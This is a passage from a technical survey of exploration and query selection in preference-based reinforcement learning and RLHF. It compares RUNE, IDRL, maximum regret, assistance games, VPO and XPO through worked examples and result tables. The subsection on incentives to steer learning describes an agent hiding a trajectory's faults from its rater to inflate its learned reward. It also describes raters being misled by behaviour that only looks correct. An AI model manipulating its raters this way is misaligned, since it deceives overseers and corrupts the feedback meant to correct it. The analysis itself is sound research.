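| Door Open | 2,000 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Door Close | 1,000 | 1.00 ± 0 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Door Close | 500 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 |
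| Window Close | 1,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Window Close | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Button Press | 20,000 | 0.46 ± 0.20 | 0.64 ± 0.18 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.35 ± 0.31 | 0.51 ± 0.27 |

RUNE never did worse on average than the other system, and on all seven tasks it did at least as well with half the queries as the other system did with the full number. Taken at face value, these results mean that RUNE needs half as many labels to do as well.

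However, the individual differences are weak evidence because the spreads are wide and most of them overlap. A result of 0.80 ± 0.40 over five runs would result if four runs succeeded every time and one failed completely, so the apparent advantage on Door Close with 500 queries could be due to a single unlucky run. Liang and colleagues also tuned the exploration settings and reported the best results, while PEBBLE kept its original settings. The consistent direction across tasks suggests a real benefit, but its size is uncertain.

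Two further tests help explain where the benefit might come from. On Door Open, the reward learned with RUNE was closer to the true reward, by a measure designed to ignore differences that don't affect which policy is best. We would expect this if the bonus produced better clips to ask about. On Window Close, cutting the queries in each session from 50 to 10 greatly reduced PEBBLE's success rate but not RUNE's. Using five or seven reward models instead of three made little difference.

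### The pair that a bonus misses

The four-trajectory example shows what a bonus like RUNE's can and cannot find. The agent's beliefs about u have a standard deviation of 0.98. B contains the feature once, so that is also the standard deviation of its return. C contains the feature three times, which gives 2.94, while A and D contain no uncertainty at all. Adding β times the standard deviation to the expected return gives these scores:

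| Trajectory | β = 0.05 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.85 | 1.78 | 4.72 |
| C | −6.45 | −3.66 | 5.16 |
| D | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The agent chooses A when β is below about 0.2, B between 0.2 and 3.8, and C above 3.8. It would choose A at RUNE's starting value of 0.05, unless the randomness in its policy produced B. Such a small bonus matters mainly when the predicted rewards are nearly equal, as they may be early in training.

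A bonus on a single trajectory doesn't depend on what the rater will compare that trajectory with. The most informative query is C against D, but no value of β makes the agent seek D, because D's return is already known. If the agent produces C and the rater compares it with an old clip of A, C does its damage and the answer yields only about 0.01 bits, because C loses almost every time whether u is 2 or 0.

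Scoring pairs by the uncertainty in their difference would not fix this. The gap between C and A has the same standard deviation, 2.94, as the gap between C and D, because the returns of A and D are both known. The two comparisons differ in how predictable the rater's answer is, which the standard deviation does not measure.

A defender of the single policy can reply that the agent has little reason to query C and D, because that pair beats A and B only over a long run of episodes. With a moderate β, the agent chooses A and B without having to calculate the long-run value of each pair. The reply fails when bad trajectories do no harm, as in a simulator, because the agent then avoids C and D for no good reason.

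Uncertainty bonuses can also lead an agent to explore trajectories that can't be the best. If a trajectory is worth either −1 or −3, it will never be better than A, but it still earns a bonus for its standard deviation. Thompson sampling ignores such a trajectory because no draw makes it the best. In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) similarly object that general-purpose criteria may pick samples that inform the reward model but not the policy.

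### Incentives to steer the learning

When one policy both earns the reward and produces the evidence about it, the agent may gain by influencing what it learns. Citing *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong and colleagues, 2020), Kaufmann and colleagues note that an agent may have an incentive to manipulate its teacher into giving feedback that is easier to optimise.

Suppose the agent can ask the rater about u in two ways. It can show B plainly and learn the true value, or film B from an angle that hides its faults, so that the rater always reports u = 2. Suppose also that it judges each plan by the score its reward model will give after the rater's report. Showing B plainly leads to a score of 2 with probability 0.4 and a score of 1 with probability 0.6, for an average of 1.4. Hiding the faults always leads to a score of 2. The agent therefore hides them and follows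 B from then on, although B's true expected return is 0.8 and A would have given 1. The agent predicts its future scores correctly, but maximising those scores is the wrong objective.

The incentive disappears if the agent judges plans by its present beliefs about u and treats an answer as evidence only to the extent that the answer depends on u. A rater who would report 2 in either case provides no evidence, so B is still worth 0.8 and the agent gains nothing by choosing the special angle. But this works only if the agent knows how the angle affects the rater. If it wrongly assumes that the rater sees everything, it will believe the report.

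Dueling Posterior Sampling and the algorithms of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues are not directly exposed to this incentive. They fix the sampled reward before computing a policy, so the policy gets no credit for changing later rewards. RUNE and the robot of Daniel and colleagues similarly train on the current predictions. An agent that planned across updates would be exposed. For example, it might act in one unbroken episode while the raters' answers came in, and consider how those answers would affect its later score.

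With all these methods, the agent can still mislead raters without planning to. If a grasp merely looks secure and the rater approves of it, the reward model learns to score it highly and training makes it more common. Kaufmann and colleagues list this exploitation of errors in human judgement as a separate concern, and it applies equally to ordinary RLHF. RUNE has a further weakness because it rewards the agent for disagreement among its reward models. Behaviour that raters judge inconsistently, or that rarely appears in a query, can sustain that disagreement and keep earning the bonus until β_t has faded.

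## The case for seeking only information that decides between policies

An uncertainty bonus can lead the agent to seek information that would not change its behaviour. The fourth answer to the dilemma is to ignore that kind of uncertainty. This approach still allows queries about bad trajectories. In the four-trajectory example, comparing C with D is a good query whenever the answer improves later behaviour by more than is lost in producing the clips.

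### Planning over beliefs

The exact way to do this is to treat the reward function as a hidden part of the environment's state, which makes the problem a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). The agent's belief is its posterior over reward functions. Answers change this belief according to known rules, so the agent can plan over beliefs as a robot plans over positions.

In the four-trajectory example, let b be the probability that u is 2, and suppose that in each round the agent acts out two trajectories and a rater compares them. The most it can expect to earn over n remaining rounds is

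V(b, n) = the maximum, over pairs, of: expected return of the pair + E[V(b′, n − 1)]

where b′ is the belief after the rater's answer and V(b, 0) is 0. With b = 0.4 and one round left, the agent acts out A twice and earns 2, because no later round could use an answer. With two rounds left, it shows A and B first. That pair earns only 1.8 on average, but the answer raises the expected return of the last round from 2 to 2.26, for a total of 4.06 instead of 4. The formula contains no exploration bonus, and the agent stops asking when answers no longer pay for themselves. It would never ask about a feature that A and B both lack.

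*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) extends this idea to a person who acts as well as answering questions. In its game, which later work calls an *assistance game*, a human and a robot share an environment and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward's parameters, θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP whose hidden states combine a state of the world with a value of θ. The robot can act optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about θ.

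One of their examples shows how the two players trade reward for information. A human makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and then a robot makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. A staple is worth 0.51 to the human and a paperclip 0.49. Two staples would earn her 1.02, slightly more than the 1 she would get from one of each. But a robot that saw two staples would infer a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 on her own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's.

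In principle, this means the agent doesn't have to choose between an informative trajectory and one that performs well, because each has a single value that includes its own return and its effect on later returns. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) makes the related point that an agent that learns and acts with one policy can consider how its actions will affect what it learns, whereas an agent that first learns a reward and then maximises it cannot. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), assistance games also remove incentives for deception, though the earlier example of the flattering camera angle shows that this requires an accurate model of the rater.

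### Why exact planning does not scale

The number of possible futures grows too quickly for an agent to consider them all. If it can ask any of 100 questions, each with two possible answers, then looking five questions ahead means considering 200⁵, or 320 billion, sequences. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that incur a penalty each time they observe a reward. It states that the long-term value of such an observation is intractable to compute, even for a row of slot machines, and uses heuristics instead.

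Assistance games add a further difficulty because the planner must also choose a rule for the human, specifying her action for every possible θ. With five actions and ten possible reward functions, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, such rules. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) remove this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. But the planner still has to work with beliefs over all the reward functions. *AssistanceZero* describes earlier assistance games as having around ten or fewer reward parameters, and aims to scale the approach to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

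The theory also assumes that human and robot agree on their policies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible. In the more recent *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues present what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. RLHF with large models requires an approximation, and several methods keep the principle that information should affect a decision but do not plan many questions ahead.

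### Information Directed Reward Learning

The most developed of these methods is Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), which Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) introduce in a paper of that name. It starts with a Bayesian posterior over reward functions and repeats four steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and train a policy for each, as in Thompson sampling. These are the *candidate policies*.
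2. Find the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the query that gives the most information about that difference.
4. Update the posterior with the answer and, at intervals, update the candidates.

When the queries run out, IDRL trains a final policy on the average reward under the posterior. Let Ĝ(π) be the agent's belief about the return of policy π, and D the answers so far. The second step chooses the pair π₁, π₂ that maximises

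H(Ĝ(π₁) − Ĝ(π₂) | D)

and the third chooses the query q that maximises

I(Ĝ(π₁) − Ĝ(π₂); answer to q | D)

where H is entropy and I is information gain. Lindner and colleagues considered seeking information about which policy is best, but this would require a probability for every possible policy. It would also spend queries on separating policies that perform almost equally well, when it hardly matters which one the agent follows.

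Both formulas become simple if the reward model is a Gaussian process and each answer is a weighted sum of rewards plus normally distributed noise. The agent's beliefs about the rewards of different states then form a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ. A policy's return is also a weighted sum of rewards, with weights f that record how often it visits each state. The difference between two returns is therefore normal as well, with variance

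vᵀ Σ v, where v = f₁ − f₂

The entropy of a normal distribution rises with its variance, so IDRL picks the two policies whose difference in return has the largest variance, then the query that would leave that variance smallest. It can calculate the remaining variance before making the query because it doesn't depend on the answer.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that collects food in a small gridworld and can ask a person to rate each item. There are four kinds of food, but walls and a limit of four moves leave only two plausible policies. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the choice depends on the apple and the corn. Suppose one policy takes the apple and the other the corn, and each item's reward has a variance of 1. The difference between the two policies' rewards then has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the cherry or the pear leaves this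 variance at 2, while rating the apple reduces it to 1 and then rating the corn reduces it to 0. IDRL needs two queries, whereas a method for learning the whole reward needs four.

### What the experiments found

Lindner and colleagues compared IDRL with random queries and several other criteria. Programs that knew the true reward answered the queries. One criterion maximised information about the whole reward, and another maximised expected improvement. A third, expected policy divergence, came from earlier work by Daniel and colleagues and favours queries that would change the current policy most. In gridworlds with 100 cells and 20 objects, IDRL found better policies than all of these from the same limited number of queries. It also did better in two small environments designed to show why the other criteria fail. In one, the agent had no control over its first ten states, so ratings of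 them were of little use. In the other, one of two paths contained the highest single reward but had the lower average, which can mislead a criterion based on finding the maximum.

In Sadigh and colleagues' driving simulator, IDRL beat the other criteria, but it only narrowly beat the one that seeks information about the whole reward. The differences were much larger in a corridor of 13 cells, where a simulated swimming or four-legged robot had to move forward and stop at a goal. The program rated clips instead of comparing them. The table gives the shortfall in return after 20 queries, so lower is better.

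| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 11.8 ± 0.9 | 15 ± 1 |
| Information about the whole reward | 13.3 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 0.5 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 ± 0.8 | 17.5 ± 0.8 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 ± 0.8 | 2.2 ± 0.8 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 4 times | 2.8 ± 0.7 | 5 ± 1 |
| IDRL, candidates updated twice | 5.1 ± 0.6 | 8 ± 1 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 ± 0.8 | 12 ± 1 |

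IDRL first queried clips near the start of the corridor and moved along it as its policies learned to travel further, while the other methods spread their queries along the whole corridor. In the small environments, IDRL's reward model usually had a larger average error than the other methods' models, even though its policy was better. This is the strongest evidence for the position, because it shows that learning a better policy does not require a more accurate reward model overall.

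Training the candidate policies takes a long time. A corridor run took about 40 hours when the candidates were updated frequently, compared with two or three for the other methods. Updating the candidates only once cut this to about 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the four-legged one. Seeking information about the reward model itself is faster because it doesn't require candidate policies, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) still uses this information to choose queries for neural networks.

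Lindner and colleagues also built a neural-network version of IDRL, which treats only the network's last layer as uncertain and maintains three candidate policies. They tested it on eight standard tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with 1,400 comparisons per task and five runs each. Averaged over the tasks, it learned good policies faster than choosing queries at random or for information about the whole reward, but it took about 80 hours to run, compared with 20 for those methods. On individual tasks, IDRL did clearly better than the alternatives on Hopper, about as well on Walker2d, and worse than random queries on HalfCheetah, the one task on which Lindner and colleagues had tuned its settings. The case for IDRL is therefore much stronger with a Gaussian process and well-chosen features than with a neural network.

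### Where the queries come from

IDRL chooses the best query from a set of candidates but does not specify how to produce that set. In the gridworlds, Lindner and colleagues allowed every possible query. In the corridor, the clips came from a fixed, noisy policy that moved along its whole length, so some behaviour served only to learn the reward. In the neural-network experiments, the clips came from the current policy and the three candidate policies.

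The last arrangement gave IDRL more varied clips than the other methods, which used clips only from the current policy. To test how much this mattered, Lindner and colleagues also ran IDRL without clips from the candidate policies. It did worse on most tasks, so part of its advantage came from generating better trajectories as well as from choosing better queries. But on the swimming task, it did better without the extra clips. Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of the variation between tasks came from differences in the available queries, and suggest trying other exploration strategies.

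In the four-trajectory example, the candidates are A and B, and their returns differ by u − 1. Anything that reveals u also reveals this difference, so IDRL would rank comparing C with D above comparing A with B. But if the clips come only from the candidates, C and D will never be available to compare. One could use IDRL's criterion to generate trajectories, as ReQueST does with its own criteria. The program would then search for the pair of clips that best distinguishes the candidates, however bad the behavior in them. IDRL would still need a way to count the harm done in producing the clips, because it assumes that acting in the environment has little downside.

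### Maximum regret

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, use a simpler criterion. They sample possible reward weights, compute the best path for each, and ask the person to compare two paths that would each be a costly mistake if the other were right. Costs take the place of rewards, and the regret of path P under weights w is

r(P, w) = cost of P under w / lowest possible cost under w

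If P is best under weights w_P and Q under w_Q, the score of the pair is

P(w_P) × P(w_Q) × [r(P, w_Q) + r(Q, w_P)]

where the first two factors are the current probabilities of the weights. A pair scores highly when both sets of weights are plausible and following the wrong one would be expensive.

Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain about the weights in three simulated tasks, with 200 runs of ten questions each. On a driving task with four features, the two methods learned equally good behaviour, although information gain learned more accurate weights. With more features, maximum regret brought three-quarters of runs close to the best behaviour after eight questions, while information gain still had a median error of about 5% after ten. In a navigation task with 19 weights, both methods estimated the weights poorly, but maximum regret still found the best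 path in nearly every run after five questions, so a robot can evidently learn what to do well before it learns the reward accurately.

Maximum regret also produced questions that were easier to answer, because the two paths usually differed a lot in cost. On the four-feature task, the simulated person answered correctly 94% of the time, compared with 84% for information gain. But maximum regret did worse in Lindner and colleagues' experiments than Wilde and colleagues had reported. Lindner's team had no access to the original code and could not tell whether the reward model, the environment or the criterion's implementation was responsible.

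### Expected value of information

Neither IDRL nor maximum regret accounts for whether an answer would be worth the rater's time. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) uses the *expected value of information*, the expected improvement in the agent's choice after hearing the answer. The expected gains per later episode in the four-trajectory example are expected values of information. The table shows how the criteria score the same pairs. In its last column, the unknown feature in C is replaced with one that A and B lack. The maximum-regret scores use differences in return, as Lindner and colleagues do, because ratios need positive rewards.

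| Criterion | A and B | C and D | C and D, irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the reward | 0.15 bits | 0.70 bits | 0.70 bits |
| IDRL | 0.15 bits | 0.70 bits | 0 |
| Maximum regret | 0.48 | never considered | never considered |
| Expected value of information | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0 |

Maximum regret excludes C and D because neither is the best trajectory under any reward. It avoids the useless query in the last column but misses the useful one beside it.

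In Myers and colleagues' method, a robot first learns how valuable each action would be under many possible tasks. Once deployed, it keeps a probability for each task and asks a person to choose between two actions only when the expected value of the answer exceeds a set threshold. For example, a simulated car stuck behind a slower one asked whether to brake or overtake, since cautious and aggressive drivers would prefer different actions.

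Myers and colleagues tested this with 22 people, comparing the new method with one that asked at random times and one that asked when the value of the best action was uncertain. Drivers using the new method answered 8.2 questions on average, compared with 8.8 and 10.3 for the other methods. They also agreed more strongly that the car asked at important moments (5.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 and 4.0). The uncertainty-based method repeated its previous question 8.5 times on average, whereas the new method never did. An answer can leave that uncertainty unresolved, so an agent that asks whenever it is uncertain may ask again.

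The method looks only one question ahead, so it can stop too soon. If the probability that u is 2 were 0.2 instead of 0.4, a single answer in favour of B would raise it to only 0.40, and the agent would still choose A. The expected value of that question is zero, so the agent would not ask. Two answers in favour of B would raise the probability to 0.65 and change its choice. Exact planning would account for this, and IDRL would also keep asking, because one answer still provides 0.10 bits about the difference between A and B. Myers and colleagues recognise the problem, but point out that their method also has an opposite bias, because it values actions as if later uncertainty will resolve itself. They suggest that the two errors may partly cancel.

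### When no candidate is good

IDRL can identify the best of its candidate policies, but it does not evaluate policies outside that set. If all the reward functions sampled from the posterior give a backflip a low score, no candidate will perform one, and the agent will use its queries to decide between hopping and kicking. This is more likely when the reward functions are neural networks trained on similar clips. Even if one sampled reward function favours backflips, the policy trained on it may not learn to do them.

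Defenders can point out that every method must eventually train a policy, so knowing that raters like backflips won't help if training can't find a backflip even with the right reward. This addresses the worry about failed training, but not the worry that the reward model is confidently wrong. A method that explores more widely might show raters a backflip, by chance or by design, and their feedback would correct the error.

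The corridor experiments suggest that IDRL can still work with poor candidate policies, though less well. It beat the other methods even when it updated its candidates only once, at the start of training. But its shortfall was three times as large as with 20 updates for the swimming robot, and more than five times as large for the four-legged one. The reward in those experiments was also a weighted sum of known features, and the clips covered the whole corridor. An agent without these advantages would have more reason to use some of its queries on behaviour that none of its candidates produces.

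### When the environment changes

A more fundamental objection is that information which is irrelevant now may matter later. If someone removes a wall in the gridworld and the robot can reach the pear, it will not have learned whether to collect the fruit. Mindermann and colleagues' flight-buying program failed in this way. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL is designed to find a good policy in a single environment and may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises.

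Wilde and colleagues offer a partial defence. They generated 200 estimates of the reward for each of 40 simulated drivers and tested them after moving the other car. An estimate's performance in the new scenes had a correlation of 0.92 with its performance in the original scene, but only 0.28 with the accuracy of its weights. With more features, the figures were 0.80 and 0.27. Good behaviour is therefore some evidence that a reward will transfer, at least when features such as speed matter everywhere. In the navigation task, where each feature described one part of the map, neither measure predicted how well an estimate would transfer. The test also used randomly generated estimates, so it does not show that rewards learned by maximum regret transfer better.

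Lindner and colleagues propose choosing queries that lead to good policies across a distribution of environments. The pear would then be worth asking about if the robot might later be able to reach it. Someone would have to specify the distribution, and the agent would need candidate policies for many environments, adding to the already large amount of computation. The wider the distribution, the more of the reward becomes relevant to some decision. If the agent might face any environment, seeking only the information that decides between policies would mean learning almost the whole reward, as REGIME does.

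## Whether optimism asks the comparisons that matter

An optimistic agent tries an uncertain option because it will either earn a high return or learn that the option is bad. In RLHF, what the agent learns depends on what the rater compares that option with. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for language models, where several methods use the same kind of optimism but pair responses differently.

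### How the reference policy hides good responses

In *online RLHF*, a language model keeps producing new responses for raters as it trains, instead of learning from a fixed set of comparisons. In each round, a rater compares two responses to a prompt x, and training then updates the policy π to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

where y is a response from π, r is its reward and π_ref is the reference policy. The second expectation is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Gen Li and Yuling Yan, in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, cite values of about 0.01 to 0.02 as the best for InstructGPT.

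The best policy under this penalty multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. Suppose the reference policy writes an excellent response once in a million attempts, and its reward is 1 higher than that of an ordinary response. With β = 1, the best policy writes it fewer than three times in a million, so under a penalty this strong, raters would almost never see it. If people would have wanted that response, the objective is at fault, and better exploration can't correct it.

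With a weak penalty of β = 0.05, the multiplier exp(20) is about 485 million, and the best policy produces the excellent response 99.8% of the time. But training starts from the reference policy whatever the value of β, and that policy would take about 500,000 pairs on average to produce one containing the excellent response. Until then, raters compare ordinary responses with each other, and their answers don't lead training to make the excellent one more common.

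Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove a version of this for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a popular method that needs no separate reward model. DPO reverses the formula for the best policy, which gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

The language model therefore implies a reward for every response, and DPO trains it directly to maximize the probability of the raters' answers. Online DPO alternates between this training and collecting comparisons of two responses from the current policy. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration because the policy produces new behaviour only by chance.

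When the problem is a single choice between two responses, for any β below about 0.087, some reference policy gives online DPO at least a fixed probability of staying 1/8 or more below the best possible J for up to ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 260 rounds with β = 0.02 and 134,000 with β = 0.01. Sampling from the current policy doesn't prevent this, because the current policy, like the reference policy, rarely produces one of the two responses.

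### Optimism without an uncertainty estimate

RUNE and the other optimistic methods described earlier compute a bonus from an explicit estimate of uncertainty. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, consider such estimates extremely difficult to obtain for large language models. Their method, VPO, instead biases the reward model towards high rewards as it fits the raters' answers. It chooses the reward function r that maximises

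log-likelihood of the answers + α J*(r)

where J*(r) is the highest value of J that any policy could reach if r were true, and α sets the strength of the optimism. Where the answers determine the reward, changing it would reduce the likelihood. Where they leave it open, the second term favours whichever reward would let the best policy achieve more.

Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so without a restriction VPO could add 100 to every reward and raise J* by 100 without changing how well the rewards fit the comparisons. VPO therefore requires the reward to average zero over the responses of a fixed *calibration policy*, π_cal. Its optimism then applies to how much better the best policy could do than π_cal.

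This restriction also makes J* easy to compute. For the best policy under r, the quantity r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) is the same for every response to a prompt, and its average over prompts is J*(r). Averaging it over the responses of π_cal removes the reward, which leaves

J*(r) = −β E_cal[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Optimism thus becomes one extra term in DPO, which lowers the probability of responses that π_cal would give. No ensemble is needed.

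Two other methods from the same month, May 2024, use similar terms. XPO, by Xie and colleagues, subtracts a multiple of the log-probability of responses sampled from the reference policy. SELM, from *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024), adds an optimism term when fitting the reward and reduces the problem to a similar training objective. VPO draws both responses in a pair from the current policy, while XPO draws one from the current policy and one from the reference policy. Li and Yan class both SELM and XPO as methods whose calibration policy is the reference policy.

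The guarantees differ too. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, VPO's regret bound over T rounds grows in proportion to √(dT), the usual rate for optimistic methods. But the bound also contains the factor exp(2C + C/β), where C is the limit on the size of the weights. With C = 1 and β = 0.02, that factor is about 4 × 10²².

XPO's guarantee has no factor of exp(1/β) and does not require linear rewards. It bounds the shortfall in J of the best policy found in T rounds by roughly

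exp(2r_max) √(C_cov log|Π| / T)

where r_max is the largest possible reward and |Π| is the number of policies that training could produce. C_cov measures how well a single distribution of responses could cover everything those policies might write. Xie and colleagues assume that the best policy is among them and that none strays too far from the reference policy. The number of comparisons needed grows as exp(4r_max), a factor of 55 when r_max is 1 and 485 million when it is 5. They also note that *Self-Exploring Language Models* offers no guarantee of this kind.

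These papers report modest gains. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with another model as the rater. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a program rates a model's responses above those of a strong baseline, XPO scored 29.35 and DPO 27.33. On the similar Arena-Hard benchmark, XPO scored 27.2 and DPO 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change win rates by up to 3 or 4 points, more than either gap. However, XPO roughly matched a model from earlier work that had generated four times as many responses.

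Cen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model with VPO for three rounds and compared it with DPO results published for SELM. VPO scored 22.15 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 22.19. On MT-Bench, which is scored out of ten, VPO scored 7.61 and DPO 7.46. In a separate summarisation test, VPO's win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than online DPO's but ended higher. *Self-Exploring Language Models* reports consistent improvements on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench for both Zephyr and Llama 3.

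### Three responses and a missing comparison

Li and Yan explain how VPO's optimism can lead it to collect the wrong comparisons. Their example has no prompt and only three possible responses. Response y₀ has a reward of 1, and y₁ and y₂ each have a reward of 0. The reference policy gives all three the same probability, so VPO begins by choosing each a third of the time. The calibration policy produces y₀ more than half the time.

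With probability 4/9, the first pair does not contain y₀. The rater's answer then gives no information about how y₀ compares with the other two responses, so it doesn't constrain VPO's optimism about the gap between them. Because the calibration policy mostly produces y₀, this optimism favors rating the other responses far above it. The fitted reward of y₀ is 0, the lowest allowed, and at least one of the others receives r_max. The updated policy produces y₀ with probability at most 1/(2 + exp(r_max/β)), which is about 1 in 22,000 when r_max is ten times β.

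An agent that observed its reward would correct the mistake the first time it tried y₁ and received 0. VPO shows the rater two more responses from the same policy, nearly always y₁ and y₂, and the answers indicate only that these two are about equally good, not whether both have reward r_max or both have reward 0. Like the bonus in the four-trajectory example, VPO's optimism makes certain responses more likely without ensuring that the rater compares them with the response that would settle the question.

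If r_max is at least 3β, then with probability at least 4/(9e), or about 0.16, VPO stays at least 1/2 below the best possible J from the second round until round ½ exp(r_max/β). That is about 11,000 rounds when r_max/β is 10, and about 2.6 × 10²¹ when it is 50, as with r_max = 1 and β = 0.02. Changing α doesn't help, because none of the answers contradicts the optimistic reward.

Xie and colleagues had already warned that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration when β is small, even if the reference policy covers the good responses. Li and Yan give an example where this happens, which shows that the exponential factor in VPO's guarantee is not merely the result of a loose proof.

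However, VPO's failure in this example depends on the calibration policy. Let p be the probability that π_cal gives to each of y₁ and y₂. When β is small, J* is roughly the highest reward minus the average reward under π_cal. Setting y₁ and y₂ to r_max and y₀ to 0 gives a value of (1 − 2p)r_max, while the reverse assignment gives 2p·r_max. The first is larger only when p is below 1/4, which is the condition in the proof. With a uniform calibration policy, p would be 1/3, the optimism would favour y₀, and VPO would soon try it. In their small synthetic tests, Cen and colleagues set the calibration policy equal to the reference policy, which would avoid the failure in this example.

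### Comparisons with a fixed policy

An obvious fix is to draw one response from the current policy and the other from the calibration policy. If the optimism is about the gap between y₁ and y₀, the rater can then compare those two responses directly. XPO pairs responses this way, drawing the second from a fixed reference policy.

Li and Yan give a second example in which this also fails. The rewards are 0 for y₀, r_max for y₁ and r_max − 2 for y₂. The reference policy gives y₀ with probability 1 − 2/κ, and y₁ and y₂ with probability 1/κ each. If κ is large, nearly every query compares y₀ with one of the two good responses, and the good response wins.

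Suppose r_max is 10. By the Bradley–Terry formula, y₁ beats y₀ with probability 0.99995 and y₂ beats y₀ with probability 0.9997. A rater would need to answer thousands of questions to reveal the difference. If the rater compared y₁ with y₂ directly, y₁ would win 88% of the time, and a handful of answers would usually be enough. As long as y₁ and y₂ win every comparison with y₀, the fitted reward is r_max for both, and the policy chooses them equally often.

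For β up to 1 and κ up to exp(r_max/β), Li and Yan prove that the scheme has at least a 1/64 chance of staying at least 0.01 below the best J until round κ or ½ exp(r_max), whichever comes first. These figures are much weaker than those in the first example, but they hold for every β in that range. When β is small, a policy that splits its responses evenly between y₁ and y₂ loses about 1 on average. The shortfall ends once the reference policy happens to produce a good response for comparison, so it lasts longest when the reference policy is poor.

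### Comparing each policy with its predecessor

Li and Yan's proposed fix is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The policy used for comparison therefore improves as training proceeds, so its responses don't keep losing easily. Each time the algorithm fits the reward, it also replaces the fixed calibration policy with the latest policy. Its optimism applies to the gap that the next comparison will measure, between new responses and those of the latest policy.

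In the first example, suppose the first two policies are uniform and y₀ is missing from the first pair. The calibration policy is then also uniform, so the optimistic reward favours y₀, by the calculation above. The next policy produces y₀ almost every time, and the other response, drawn from the previous policy, is y₁ or y₂ two times in three. The rater can then report that y₀ is better. In the second example, once y₁ and y₂ are common in successive policies, raters often compare them with each other.

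Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also pair each policy with its predecessor, but use random reward weights where Li and Yan use optimism. The regret bound for the optimistic version grows as

κ^β T^((β+1)/(β+2))

multiplied by a polynomial in the number of responses, r_max and log T. Here κ limits how much more probable the reference policy can make a bad response than one that people strongly prefer to it. With β = 0.02, the power of T is 0.505, close to the usual square root. Even if κ is a million, κ^β is only 1.3. With β = 1, the power of T rises to 0.67. Li and Yan conjecture that a slower rate is the unavoidable price of removing the exponential factors, though they leave open whether their own rate is the best possible.

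The proof covers only bandits without prompts, in which every response has a separate reward. The bound also grows with the square of the number of responses. If a language model could choose from 1,000 words and write only ten, it would have 10³⁰ possible responses, far too many for the bound to be useful. The paper gives a reason to prefer one way of pairing responses, but doesn't estimate how many comparisons a language model would need.

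### Optimism about winning instead of reward

XPO's guarantee depends exponentially on r_max because, when nearly every comparison favors the same response, it takes many comparisons to tell a reward gap of 8 from a gap of 10. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (NeurIPS 2025) points out that such gaps are common for questions with objectively correct answers. According to the paper, its algorithm, SE-POPO, is the first for which the number of comparisons needed grows only polynomially with the reward range, which resolves a problem that Xie and colleagues had left open.

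*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how SE-POPO's exploration bonus differs from earlier ones. The bonus rewards a policy for the estimated probability that its responses will beat those of a *sampler*, the policy that supplies the other response in each pair. Suppose the sampler's responses have a reward of 0. One response has an estimated reward of 5 but might be worth 10, and another has an estimated reward of 0 but might be worth 2. Optimism about reward would add 5 to the first and 2 to the second. Optimism about the probability of winning adds less than 0.01 to the first, which is already estimated to win 99% of the time, and 0.38 to the second. The bonus therefore directs the policy towards comparisons whose outcome could plausibly change.

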